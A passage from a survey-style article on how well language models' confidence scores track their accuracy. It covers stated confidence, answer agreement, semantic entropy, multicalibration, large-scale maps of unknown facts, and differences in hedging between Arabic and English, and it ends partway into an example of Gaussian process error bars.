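A quarter of the questions, such as one about the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. The better models tended to state 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess. That is encouraging, but such questions are obviously unanswerable, unlike questions about facts that a model could have learned but didn't.

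Some models barely vary the confidence scores they state. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested small models on grading students' work. Claude Haiku used 13 confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.857, while Gemini Lite used three, all near 1.0, and had an AUROC of 0.678. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and their token probabilities are a much better guide to whether an answer is correct.

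In August 2026, a very capable model gave confidence estimates that were badly calibrated but still useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. After they removed flawed and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

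But the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The selection probably also made the overconfidence look worse, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will pick many that it overestimated.

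Hedges such as "probably" also express confidence, but someone has to turn them into numbers before comparing them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including a fixed table of phrases and a second model that reads the hedge in context. For example, "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. A bad score may come from an error in the conversion rather than from the model that hedged.

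### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of answers that match the most common one as the score. If 8 of 10 answers agree, the score is 0.8. This works through any public interface, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the results were:

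| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Most common answer right | 52% | 48% |
| Calibration error of agreement | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller check on Claude models, with only 48 questions and ten answers to each, found a similar pattern. At the same level of agreement, the most common answer was wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

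Some of this agreement came from a habit of choosing certain letters regardless of content, which can make answers agree even when they are wrong. The GPT-4.1 models chose option D only about 15% of the time, wherever the right answer was. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions. Open questions have no option letters, so the multiple-choice results may understate how well agreement indicates correctness for birth dates and similar facts.

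Ding also compared three scores on 50 of the science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The calibration errors were 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True), but the sample was too small to show which method was best. Combining the three scores lowered the error to 0.13. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling once enough answers agreed, which reduced the number of answers needed per question from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors.

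### Semantic entropy

Agreement is easy to count for letters, but free answers vary in wording. It also ignores everything except the largest group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a score that handles both problems:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. A second language model makes these judgments.
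3. Work out the probability $P(c)$ of each group $c$, either by adding up the token-based probabilities of its answers and rescaling them to sum to 1, or simply by counting answers.
4. Compute the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Suppose ten answers about an economist's year of birth fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, for 1958, 1957 and 1961. Counting gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so:

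$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 \approx 1.03$$

The entropy is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. An entropy of 1.03 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2.8 answers, since $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$. If all ten answers meant the same thing, they would form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy would be 0. Ten answers with different meanings would give the maximum entropy, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats.

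Two groups of 5 would also have an agreement score of 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69. One group of 5 and five single answers would have the same agreement score but an entropy of 1.50. Semantic entropy can therefore distinguish a model whose answers are split between two dates from one that gives the same date half the time and scattered dates otherwise.

Entropy can be converted to a confidence score, with zero entropy becoming 1 and high entropy approaching 0. That score isn't necessarily the probability of being right, and checking it takes graded answers. Ten samples can also be too few to reveal disagreement. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, all ten samples will agree about 35% of the time, giving an entropy of zero.

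Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. The average AUROCs were 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. Counting answers worked about as well as using token probabilities, so the method doesn't need access to those probabilities.

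Semantic entropy did worse in later tests. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tested it on Llama-2-13B-Chat, one of the models in the original study, using four other tests of hallucination. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.59. On questions about things that don't exist, semantic entropy scored 0.51, while counting the tokens in the answer scored 0.87. The 0.790 figure is therefore specific to the kinds of question in the original study.

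The grouping step can also go wrong. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The second answer implies the first, but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. Yona and colleagues' measure of intrinsic confidence avoids this by counting only contradictions. The better method depends on whether the reader needs the exact day.

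For longer text, Farquhar and colleagues tested biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. High entropy across those answers marked a claim as doubtful. This method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true, but it took many extra model calls per paragraph.

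Researchers have looked for ways to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. Kossen and colleagues use probes, while *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics.

### Why repeated errors escape

Suppose a model gives Obama's birth date as "August 4, 1961" in all ten samples and Bils's as "March 22, 1958" in all ten. The first date is right and the second is wrong, but both have an agreement of 1.0 and a semantic entropy of 0. Any score that depends only on how the answers divide into groups will be the same for both. Taking a thousand samples would measure that division more precisely, but it wouldn't show which date is wrong.

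Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. They say it doesn't help with errors a model has learned from its training data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all have the same meaning as the original wrong one.

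Ding's data suggest that such errors can be common on hard questions. For 28% of the science questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, even though they wrote their own prompts. A few of these questions may have had a wrong answer key, and on average only two or three people ran each question.

Asking a different model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the questions Ding compared, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Each model's preference for certain letters would lead to about 5 such matches. The sample is small, but models that learned from much of the same text could well share errors. P(True) and stated confidence could in principle avoid this problem, since a model could give a low rating to an answer it always repeats. But TinyLlama's results on misconceptions show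 that these methods can fail on such errors too.

### Why next-word training can calibrate meanings

Agreement among a model's answers is useful only if it is related to the model's accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group a model's answers by meaning and use the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence in its most common answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, they explain why this confidence should match accuracy in many base models, even though training never directly rewards calibration over meanings.

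Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The part of the average penalty that depends on this split is:

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model moved to 60%, the penalty would be:

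$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

So a miscalibrated model could lower its penalty by shifting some probability away from its most probable answers, in all their wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower the penalty. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. They have only partly proved this assumption, and only partly proved which adjustments are easy.

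The adjustment has to begin with the first word. The model therefore needs an estimate, before it writes anything, of how its answers would divide among meanings. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation. The theory leads to several predictions about when calibration can fail:

- **Post-training with rewards.** The argument depends on the penalty used in next-word training. A model that earns rewards for correct answers does best by repeating its best guess, as with the biased coin.
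- **Step-by-step reasoning.** A model often can't predict its final answer until it has done the reasoning.
- **Common misconceptions.** A test made up of questions that people often get wrong isn't typical of the training text, so calibration on that text needn't carry over.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version finetuned on written examples stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between answers made calibration much worse.

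Reasoning caused a different error in base models. On school mathematics problems, the most common final answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so agreement between samples understated the models' reliability. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's spread of answers from the question alone. Models whose spread was easier to predict were better calibrated, as expected from the theory.

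This fits Kalai and Vempala's proof that a calibrated base model must make errors about arbitrary facts. If the model never saw a person's birthday in training, it should spread its guesses over many dates, so sampling repeatedly would show that it was guessing. The theory gives much less assurance about the assistants people use, because they have been through post-training and many reason before answering.

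### The methods compared

The figures below come from different models and questions, so differences between rows don't establish a ranking. A user with only a public interface can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, count how often repeated answers agree, or compute semantic entropy from the number of answers that share each meaning.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Measured performance | Main weakness |
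|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | AUROC 0.56–0.61 in the four tests shown from Phalod | Depends on wording and length |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text with repeated verdicts | One short pass, or several | AUROC 0.36–0.89 in the same four tests; 0.70 in Farquhar and colleagues | Can endorse the model's own misconceptions |
| P(IK) | Weights and graded questions | Training, then one pass per question | AUROC 0.86 on trivia, 0.61 on an unfamiliar task (Kadavath and colleagues) | New kinds of question |
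| Stated number | Text only | A few tokens | ECE 0.04 for reasoning models and 0.15 for chat models on lifespans (Michael and colleagues); AUROC 0.71 on open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | Too high on hard questions |
| Agreement | Text only | Often 10–50 answers | ECE 0.30–0.41 on science questions answered directly (Ding) | Repeated errors |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, if using counts | About ten answers, plus grouping | AUROC 0.79 (Farquhar and colleagues); 0.48–0.59 on other tests (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*) | Repeated errors and bad grouping |

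## Finding the regions where a language model is unreliable

A model that looks perfectly calibrated overall can be badly calibrated in each region. Suppose it gives every answer 70% confidence, and correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about national history but only 50 of 100 about local history. Its expected calibration error over all 200 questions is zero, but its confidence is too low for national history and too high for local history.

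Finding the split is harder than correcting for it. Anyone who knew about it could change the scores to 90% and 50%, which would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17 and raise the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74 without any new evidence about individual answers.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a case where reliability scores were accurate on average but wrong for two groups of answers. They scored Qwen3-8B's answers for how likely they were to be right, and corrected the scores subject by subject. Computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80% had an average score of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though both groups had an average score of about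 76%.

### Calibration within every group

Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within each of a chosen collection of groups, not just on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect against discrimination. A system that predicts loan repayment or cancer could be calibrated for the whole population but consistently wrong about some part of it.

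Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. Their example is a model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies citations for theorems in functional analysis. A confidence score that is perfectly calibrated overall could still be too low for all the capitals and too high for all the citations.

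Let $f$ be the confidence score and let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The error within a group $g$ is the average squared gap between each score $p$ and the share of the group's answers at that score that are right:

$$E(g) = \sum_{p} P(f = p \mid g)\,\bigl(p - P(y = 1 \mid f = p,\, g)\bigr)^2$$

The score counts as multicalibrated, up to a tolerance $\alpha$, if every group satisfies

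$$E(g) < \frac{\alpha}{P(g)}$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of all questions. In the history example, each half has an error of 0.2² = 0.04 and makes up half the questions, so the score passes only if $\alpha$ is above 0.02.

The limit is looser for small groups. At the same tolerance of 0.02, a subject that makes up 1% of the questions may have an error of up to 2. A squared gap can't exceed 1, so the requirement places no limit on that subject. Looser limits are statistically reasonable because small groups have few graded answers, but they make the guarantee weakest for obscure subjects.

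Groups can overlap. One question can be about mathematics and also need only high-school knowledge, so correcting the groups one at a time could undo earlier corrections. The basic procedure deals with this by repetition:

1. Start with any confidence score, such as P(True), and round it to a grid of values.
2. For each combination of a group and a score value, compare the score with the share of graded answers that were right.
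3. Take the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by how common it is, and move its scores to the observed share.
4. Repeat until every group passes.

Each correction improves the fit to the graded answers, and the procedure ends after fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds. But this basic version did worse than ordinary calibration on new questions, because some corrections relied on very few answers. Detommaso and colleagues improved it by correcting wider ranges of scores at once and ending the procedure when the Brier score on a separate set of answers stopped falling.

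They tested the improved version on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using four small models from 2023 or earlier. The table gives the typical gap (root mean square) between confidence and accuracy for five of the exam's 16 subject areas. "Binning" and "rescaling" don't use groups. Binning replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, and rescaling fits one smooth curve to all the scores.

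| Subject | No correction | Binning | Rescaling | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Security | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Religion | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Medicine | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| History | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Multicalibration beat binning in 12 of the 16 areas and rescaling in all 16, but its lead over rescaling was usually tiny. Most of the original error therefore came from a general fault in the scores that a single curve could fix. The case for using groups is weaker than the theory suggests, at least for the groups used here.

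### Choosing the groups

Bank and hospital records already include people's age and sex, but questions typed into a chat window don't come sorted into groups. Someone has to define the groups, and a system has to be able to tell which groups a question belongs to before it knows whether the answer is right.

Detommaso and colleagues grouped prompts in two ways. The first converts prompts into vectors and clusters similar ones. The second has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or involves mathematics. The results in the table come from the second method. People can understand its groups and easily add more, but it requires extra model calls for every new prompt, and the accuracy of the labels depends on the model that assigns them.

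Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or went back on an earlier claim. This lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with correcting by subject alone. Groups based only on reasoning also improved calibration across subjects, although the procedure never used the subjects. The method needs only a stable statistical link between the written reasoning and the errors, so the reasoning need not be an honest account of how the model reached its answer. The method can't be used when the reasoning is hidden or the model answers without any.

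Dividing questions into narrower groups shows more precisely where a model is unreliable, but it requires more graded answers. If a model is right about 70% of the time on some subject, measuring that to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 graded answers. With 50 answers, the margin is about 13 points. Checking calibration at several confidence levels takes a similar number of answers at each level. A developer can grade that many for medicine, but probably not for the economic history of one Belgian province. Correcting the model's confidence using these answers also works only for questions like the graded ones. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the correction gives no guarantee for prompts written to defeat it.

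### A map of 791,060 facts

Researchers can test a model on a very large number of individual facts instead of choosing broad groups. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) did this for facts about Arab culture in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, across 13 domains and every level of popularity, and had a language model write an Arabic and an English question about each one. They then tested five other models with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 12B and 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B.

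Each model answered every question eight times in each language. The researchers labelled a fact "known" in that language if at least 75% of the answers were right, "weak" if at least 25% were, and "unknown" otherwise. With eight usable answers, "unknown" means at most one was right. *Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts questions into mastered, confused and missing, and uses the labels to choose training material.

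The share of facts that were unknown ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama in Arabic. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, the share was at least 58% for every model. These shares are somewhat too high, because the automatic grader misgraded 5–13% of answers, mostly by marking right answers wrong.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model recalled 6.5% of the facts in Arabic and 10.0% in English. The 31-billion-parameter model recalled 12.9% and 17.0%, so it still missed most of them. The smaller model also missed 98% of the facts that the larger one missed.

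Aijaz and colleagues argue that the unknown facts are missing from the models, not just hard to recall, because all eight attempts at an answer were wrong for 91–98% of them. Eight wrong answers can't establish that, since Gekhman and colleagues found cases where a probe ranked the right answer first although the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts. Whether a fact is missing or just hard to recall hardly matters to a user, because the model doesn't give the answer either way.

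### Whether models lack the same facts

If different models lack the same facts, a developer could use a map of one model's gaps to warn where another may be unreliable. Aijaz and colleagues compared pairs of models, dividing the number of facts unknown to both by the number unknown to at least one. For models from different families, this overlap was 0.75 to 0.91. The same calculation for known facts gave 0.16 to 0.61.

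Relative to chance, the models agree more about what they know than about what they don't, although these figures and the paper's title make ignorance look much more shared. Two large sets of facts overlap a great deal by chance. If two unrelated models each lacked a random 85% of the facts, the overlap between their unknown sets would be 0.74. In Arabic, the overlap between unknown sets was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would produce, while the overlap between known sets was 5 to 12 times, as one would expect if the models all learned the most widely repeated facts.

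A map of the facts one model lacks still helps predict which facts another model lacks. When one model lacked a fact, a model from another family also lacked it in 76–99% of cases. That is 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knows none of the facts in the collection. So a developer with a new model could start from an existing map and test only part of the collection.

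### How much testing a map needs

Producing all the results took 1,243 hours on machines with eight H100 processors each. Much of this computation was avoidable, because unknown facts are easy to identify. When a model got a fact wrong on a single attempt, the full test also labelled it unknown 91–97% of the time. By comparison, calling every fact unknown would have been right 71–88% of the time.

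Telling known facts from weak ones took at least four attempts. The weak label is also unstable. When the researchers repeated the test on about 5,000 facts with Gemma 4 12B, 98.9% of the unknown labels stayed the same but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. They therefore recommend trying every fact once and making more attempts only where the first is right. This would cut the work for that model from about 39 machine-hours to 7, and would cut it by a factor of two to three for the models that reason before answering.

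Once fitted, a probe on the model's activations needs no answers. Its AUROC for separating known from unknown facts was 0.95 for Llama, 0.92 for the smaller Gemma and 0.89 for the larger one. The question's length or the subject's popularity alone gave at most 0.60, so the probe wasn't just detecting how popular the subject was. Aijaz and colleagues fitted probes for only these three models. They also left out the weak facts and any unknown fact that a model had got right once, so a probe would probably do worse on the full range of facts.

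### Reasoning about facts the model lacks

Two of the three models that Aijaz and colleagues tested with reasoning wrote about twice as much reasoning when they didn't know the fact. Gemma 4 12B averaged 1,062 tokens on unknown facts in Arabic and 561 on known ones. For gpt-oss-120B, the averages were 412 and 210. Qwen3.6 wrote about the same amount for both.

At least 98.8% of the reasoning on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. Most of this follows from the labels, since a fact counts as unknown only if nearly all the answers are wrong. Varying the amount of reasoning is a better test of whether it helps. On a sample of 150,001 facts, raising gpt-oss-120B's effort setting from low to high increased its average reasoning from 73 to 1,420 tokens. The share of facts classed as known rose from 11.5% to 16.1% in Arabic. In English it was 21.2% at low effort and 23.2% at medium, then fell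 slightly at high. Nearly half the high-effort answers were cut off before the model finished reasoning, so the high-effort figures are rough.

This fits Gekhman and colleagues' findings on recall. Reasoning helps models recall some facts, and turning it on raised the share of facts Gemma knew in Arabic from 6.5% to 9.0%, a large relative gain. But models still can't recall most obscure facts this way, so reasoning at length about one is a poor substitute for a search.

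Aijaz and colleagues also used the recorded answers to simulate a system that checks whether the model knows a fact before letting it answer. These are the results for Gemma 4 12B in Arabic:

| System | Right | Wrong, without a hedge | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything directly | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Reasons before every answer | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| Answers only if a trial answer was right | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
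| Same, but looks up the rest | 87.3% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

The check cut wrong answers by a factor of 56 and right answers by only 1.6 percentage points. But it decides whether to let the model answer by comparing a trial answer with the correct one, which a real system wouldn't have for a new question. The simulation therefore shows how much a very good signal of knowledge would help, and a real system would have to use a weaker one, such as a probe. The last row also assumes a search that always finds the sentence containing the fact.

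These results all come from open models tested on one collection of facts in two languages. The best closed models answer many more obscure questions in Li's tests, so the share of facts they don't know would probably be lower. Nobody outside the companies that own those models could fit a probe to them.

### The same model in two languages

The finding with the most direct consequences for users is about language. When Llama 3.1 lacked a fact, it hedged on 51.5% of the questions in Arabic and only 5.0% in English. Aijaz and colleagues counted any of 13 phrases such as "I don't know" as a hedge, including outright abstention, and counted a question if any of the eight answers contained one. All five models hedged more in Arabic:

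| Model | Unknown facts with a hedge, Arabic | Unknown facts with a hedge, English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

Someone who used Llama in Arabic might reasonably conclude that it often admits when it doesn't know an answer. In English, it would simply give them a wrong answer to nearly every such question. So a developer who tests whether a model admits its gaps in one language can't assume that the result holds in another.

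The reliability of confidence scores also varies by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured calibration in over 100 languages and eight model families. Models trained mainly for English, such as Llama 3, were well calibrated only in English. Aya, a multilingual family, was overconfident in every language, including English. The Llama models' scores are therefore most trustworthy in English, the language in which Llama 3.1 gives the fewest verbal warnings. The paper suggests that training dominated by English shapes a model's last layer, and it reports that earlier layers give better-calibrated scores for other languages.

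### Different kinds of gap

A model can lack an answer because the subject doesn't exist, the event came after training, the fact is obscure, or someone removed the answer from a document. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 750 questions of each kind, called EHQ-3000, and tested 14 models on them with reasoning switched off. For the last kind, the model reads a short document in which "[REDACTED]" replaces the value the question asks for.

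They combined three measurements into one score:

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,R + 0.45\,(1 - W) + 0.25\,(1 - \mathrm{ECE})$$

$R$ is the share of questions on which the model abstained or hedged, $W$ is the share it answered wrongly without hedging, and ECE is the calibration error of its unhedged answers. GPT-4o mini had the lowest overall score, 0.31, and Claude 5 Sonnet had the highest, 0.81.

Models did best with the removed values, averaging 0.68, and worst with obscure facts, averaging 0.40. Scores varied most on invented people, places and works, from 0.11 for a model that nearly always made up a description to 0.93 for one that nearly always refused to give one.

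The low score for obscure facts is partly a result of the formula. Abstaining adds 0.75 to the first two parts of the score, while a right answer without a hedge adds only 0.45. Models gave such answers to 24% of the obscure questions and earned less credit than if they had abstained. Still, on a set of facts chosen to be hard to know, the main concern is wrong answers without a hedge, and the formula gives no credit for those.

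Models that did well on invented subjects also tended to do well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 among the three. Performance on removed values had almost no correlation with performance on the other three, though with only 14 models the true relationship could be moderate. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented subjects and first on removed values, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented subjects and eleventh on removed values. The difference makes sense because a model has to notice a gap in a document by reading it, and internal signals of familiarity can't help. A company that wants a model to answer from its own files should test it on files with missing information rather than rely on its record with invented names.

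Şenol and colleagues also checked whether models were just refusing everything. The models abstained or hedged on 96.6% of the questions when the documents were missing the relevant values, and answered 99.2% correctly when the values were put back. The researchers did no such check for the other three kinds. A model that refuses every question about an unfamiliar name would do very well on invented people, even if it also refused questions about many real people.

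The automatic labels undercounted hedging and abstention by about 14 percentage points compared with human labels on a sample of 560 answers. The undercount was smaller for Claude models than for the others, which exaggerated Claude's lead, but the four Claude models still ranked highest with the human labels.

### Relations and the number of possible answers

Facts also differ in the relation they express, such as where someone died or who wrote a book. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) measured calibration on 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, using models of up to 12 billion parameters. For each fact, they turned every possible answer into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and took the sentence with the highest probability as the model's answer. Its confidence was that sentence's share of the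 sentences' total probability.

The researchers pooled the relations, so their results don't show whether models are better calibrated about places of death than about films. They did find that confidence depends on how many possible answers the test includes, which can distort such a comparison. When they removed options from relations with 60 possible answers, the smallest models' calibration got worse. For larger models, the calibration error stabilized only with 15 to 20 options.

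The same effect explained most of a large difference between two sets of questions. The first set had four options per question and an average calibration error of 0.48, while the second, which covered the 60 relations, had an average error of 0.21. When Kissling and colleagues cut the options to five for part of the second set, models with similar accuracy had nearly the same calibration error on both. A region can therefore look weak because of the test's format, and a fair comparison of relations has to give each the same number of plausible answers.

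A region measured with a single phrasing of each fact can also look more or less reliable than it would with another phrasing. For one model, averaging the confidence over five phrasings of each fact, and counting it as zero for any phrasing that led to a different answer, lowered calibration error from 0.15 to 0.02.

### Difficulty

Models tend to be most overconfident in the regions where they fail most often. The lifespan test by Michael and colleagues measures how strong this tendency is, using life tables to find the highest chance any guess could have of being right. For every 10 percentage points that this chance fell, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in chat models and 2 points in reasoning models. It rose by 10 points in Claude Haiku 3, which means the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

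The reasoning models o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific figures from the life tables in half or more of their answers, so they had probably learned the tables in training, which may have helped them. But Michael and colleagues found the same pattern, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, in the answers that showed no sign of using these figures.

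High average confidence is therefore poor evidence that the model is reliable on a subject. A correction fitted to easy questions will also leave the confidence scores on hard ones too high.

### Searching for weak topics automatically

Aijaz and colleagues tested every fact in their collection, which is possible only when the collection is limited in size. Automated searches use fewer questions to look for the topics where a model is unreliable. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) applies this approach to a very large body of reference text. A simple search would test the model with a few questions on many topics, then with more questions on topics similar to those where it failed.

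The topics that a search identifies as weak will look worse than they are, whatever method it uses. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every one of 1,000 topics, and a search asks 10 questions about each. By chance alone, the model will get four or fewer right on about 47 topics, and the search will wrongly report them as weak. The model's accuracy on new questions about those topics would be about 70%. An unbiased estimate of a region's error rate has to come from questions that weren't used to find the region.

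A search for errors can find where a language model is unreliable, but it doesn't measure how common errors are overall. To estimate the overall error rate, evaluators also need to test the model on questions drawn at random from the whole collection.

### Asking a model to forecast its accuracy on a subject

It would take much less work to ask a model how well it would do on a subject. A user could ask, "If I gave you 100 questions about economists' birth dates, how many would you get right?" and use the reply to decide whether to ask any of them. Gottesman and Geva's probe predicted accuracy on individual subjects fairly well, so the model's internal states do carry this kind of information, but the model may not be able to report it.

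Confidence in individual answers gives an indirect indication. If a model judged its abilities well, its average confidence on a set of questions would match its score. Michael and colleagues report both figures for several sets. In this table, each entry gives the average confidence first and the share of right answers second:

| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
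| Science trivia | 92% / 97% | 92% / 97% | 95% / 98% |
| Reading comprehension | 79% / 93% | 83% / 99% | 93% / 99% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% / 85% | 92% / 84% | 99% / 85% |
| Law-school logic puzzles | 86% / 36% | 71% / 45% | 98% / 97% |

GPT-4o got 36% of the logic puzzles and 93% of the reading questions right, but it was more confident about the puzzles. Gemini was most confident about the true-or-false trivia, its worst subject. Claude Sonnet 4 was least confident on its worst subject, but its confidence there was still 26 percentage points too high. A user who relied on average confidence to find a model's weakest subject would often have picked the wrong one. There were only 86 logic puzzles, but that is far too many for chance to explain a gap of 50 points.

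The average of a model's separate judgments about its answers may differ from its forecast for the whole test. A person can feel sure of each answer in an exam but expect, from experience, to get a fifth of them wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest, as future research, asking a model for its expected score on a whole test and how certain it is of that estimate. This would distinguish a model that overrates its ability from one that is merely too certain of its estimate.

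Such a test would need subjects whose difficulty isn't obvious from their names. Any model can predict a low score on obscure birthdays, because people have written a lot about how badly language models do on them. Pairs of equally obscure subjects would work better, if the model has learned one subject in each pair much better than the other. If a second model, given only the subjects' names, could predict the first model's scores as well as the first model could, the first model's predictions would not be evidence that it has special access to its own knowledge.

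## How other learned systems mark the regions where they are unreliable

Some learned systems routinely report how far to trust each prediction. The simplest is the Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a value at a new place from measurements at other places. Geologists have used it since the 1960s, under the name kriging, to estimate what lies between boreholes.

### Error bars that widen away from the data

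A Gaussian process starts with an assumption about how closely the values at two places go together. A function $k(x, x')$ expresses this, and it usually shrinks as the places get further apart. The variance of the prediction at a new place $x_*$ is:

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\,(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_*$$

The first term is the uncertainty before any measurements, and the rest is the amount the measurements remove. The list $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds the value of $k$ between the new place and each measured one, so distant measurements remove little. The matrix $K$ holds the values of $k$ among the measured places, which avoids double-counting the information that neighbouring measurements share. The variance of the measurement error is $\sigma_n^2$, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

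Suppose a surveyor measures the height of the ground at three points on a straight road, 0, 1 and 4 km from its start, with no measurement error. Suppose also that heights in the area typically differ from their average by 10 m, and that $k = 100\,e^{-d^2/2}$ for two points $d$ km apart. The square root of the variance then gives the typical error:

| Point on the road | Distance to nearest measurement | Typical error |
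|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 km | 0 m |
| 0.5 km | 0.5 km | 1.7 m |
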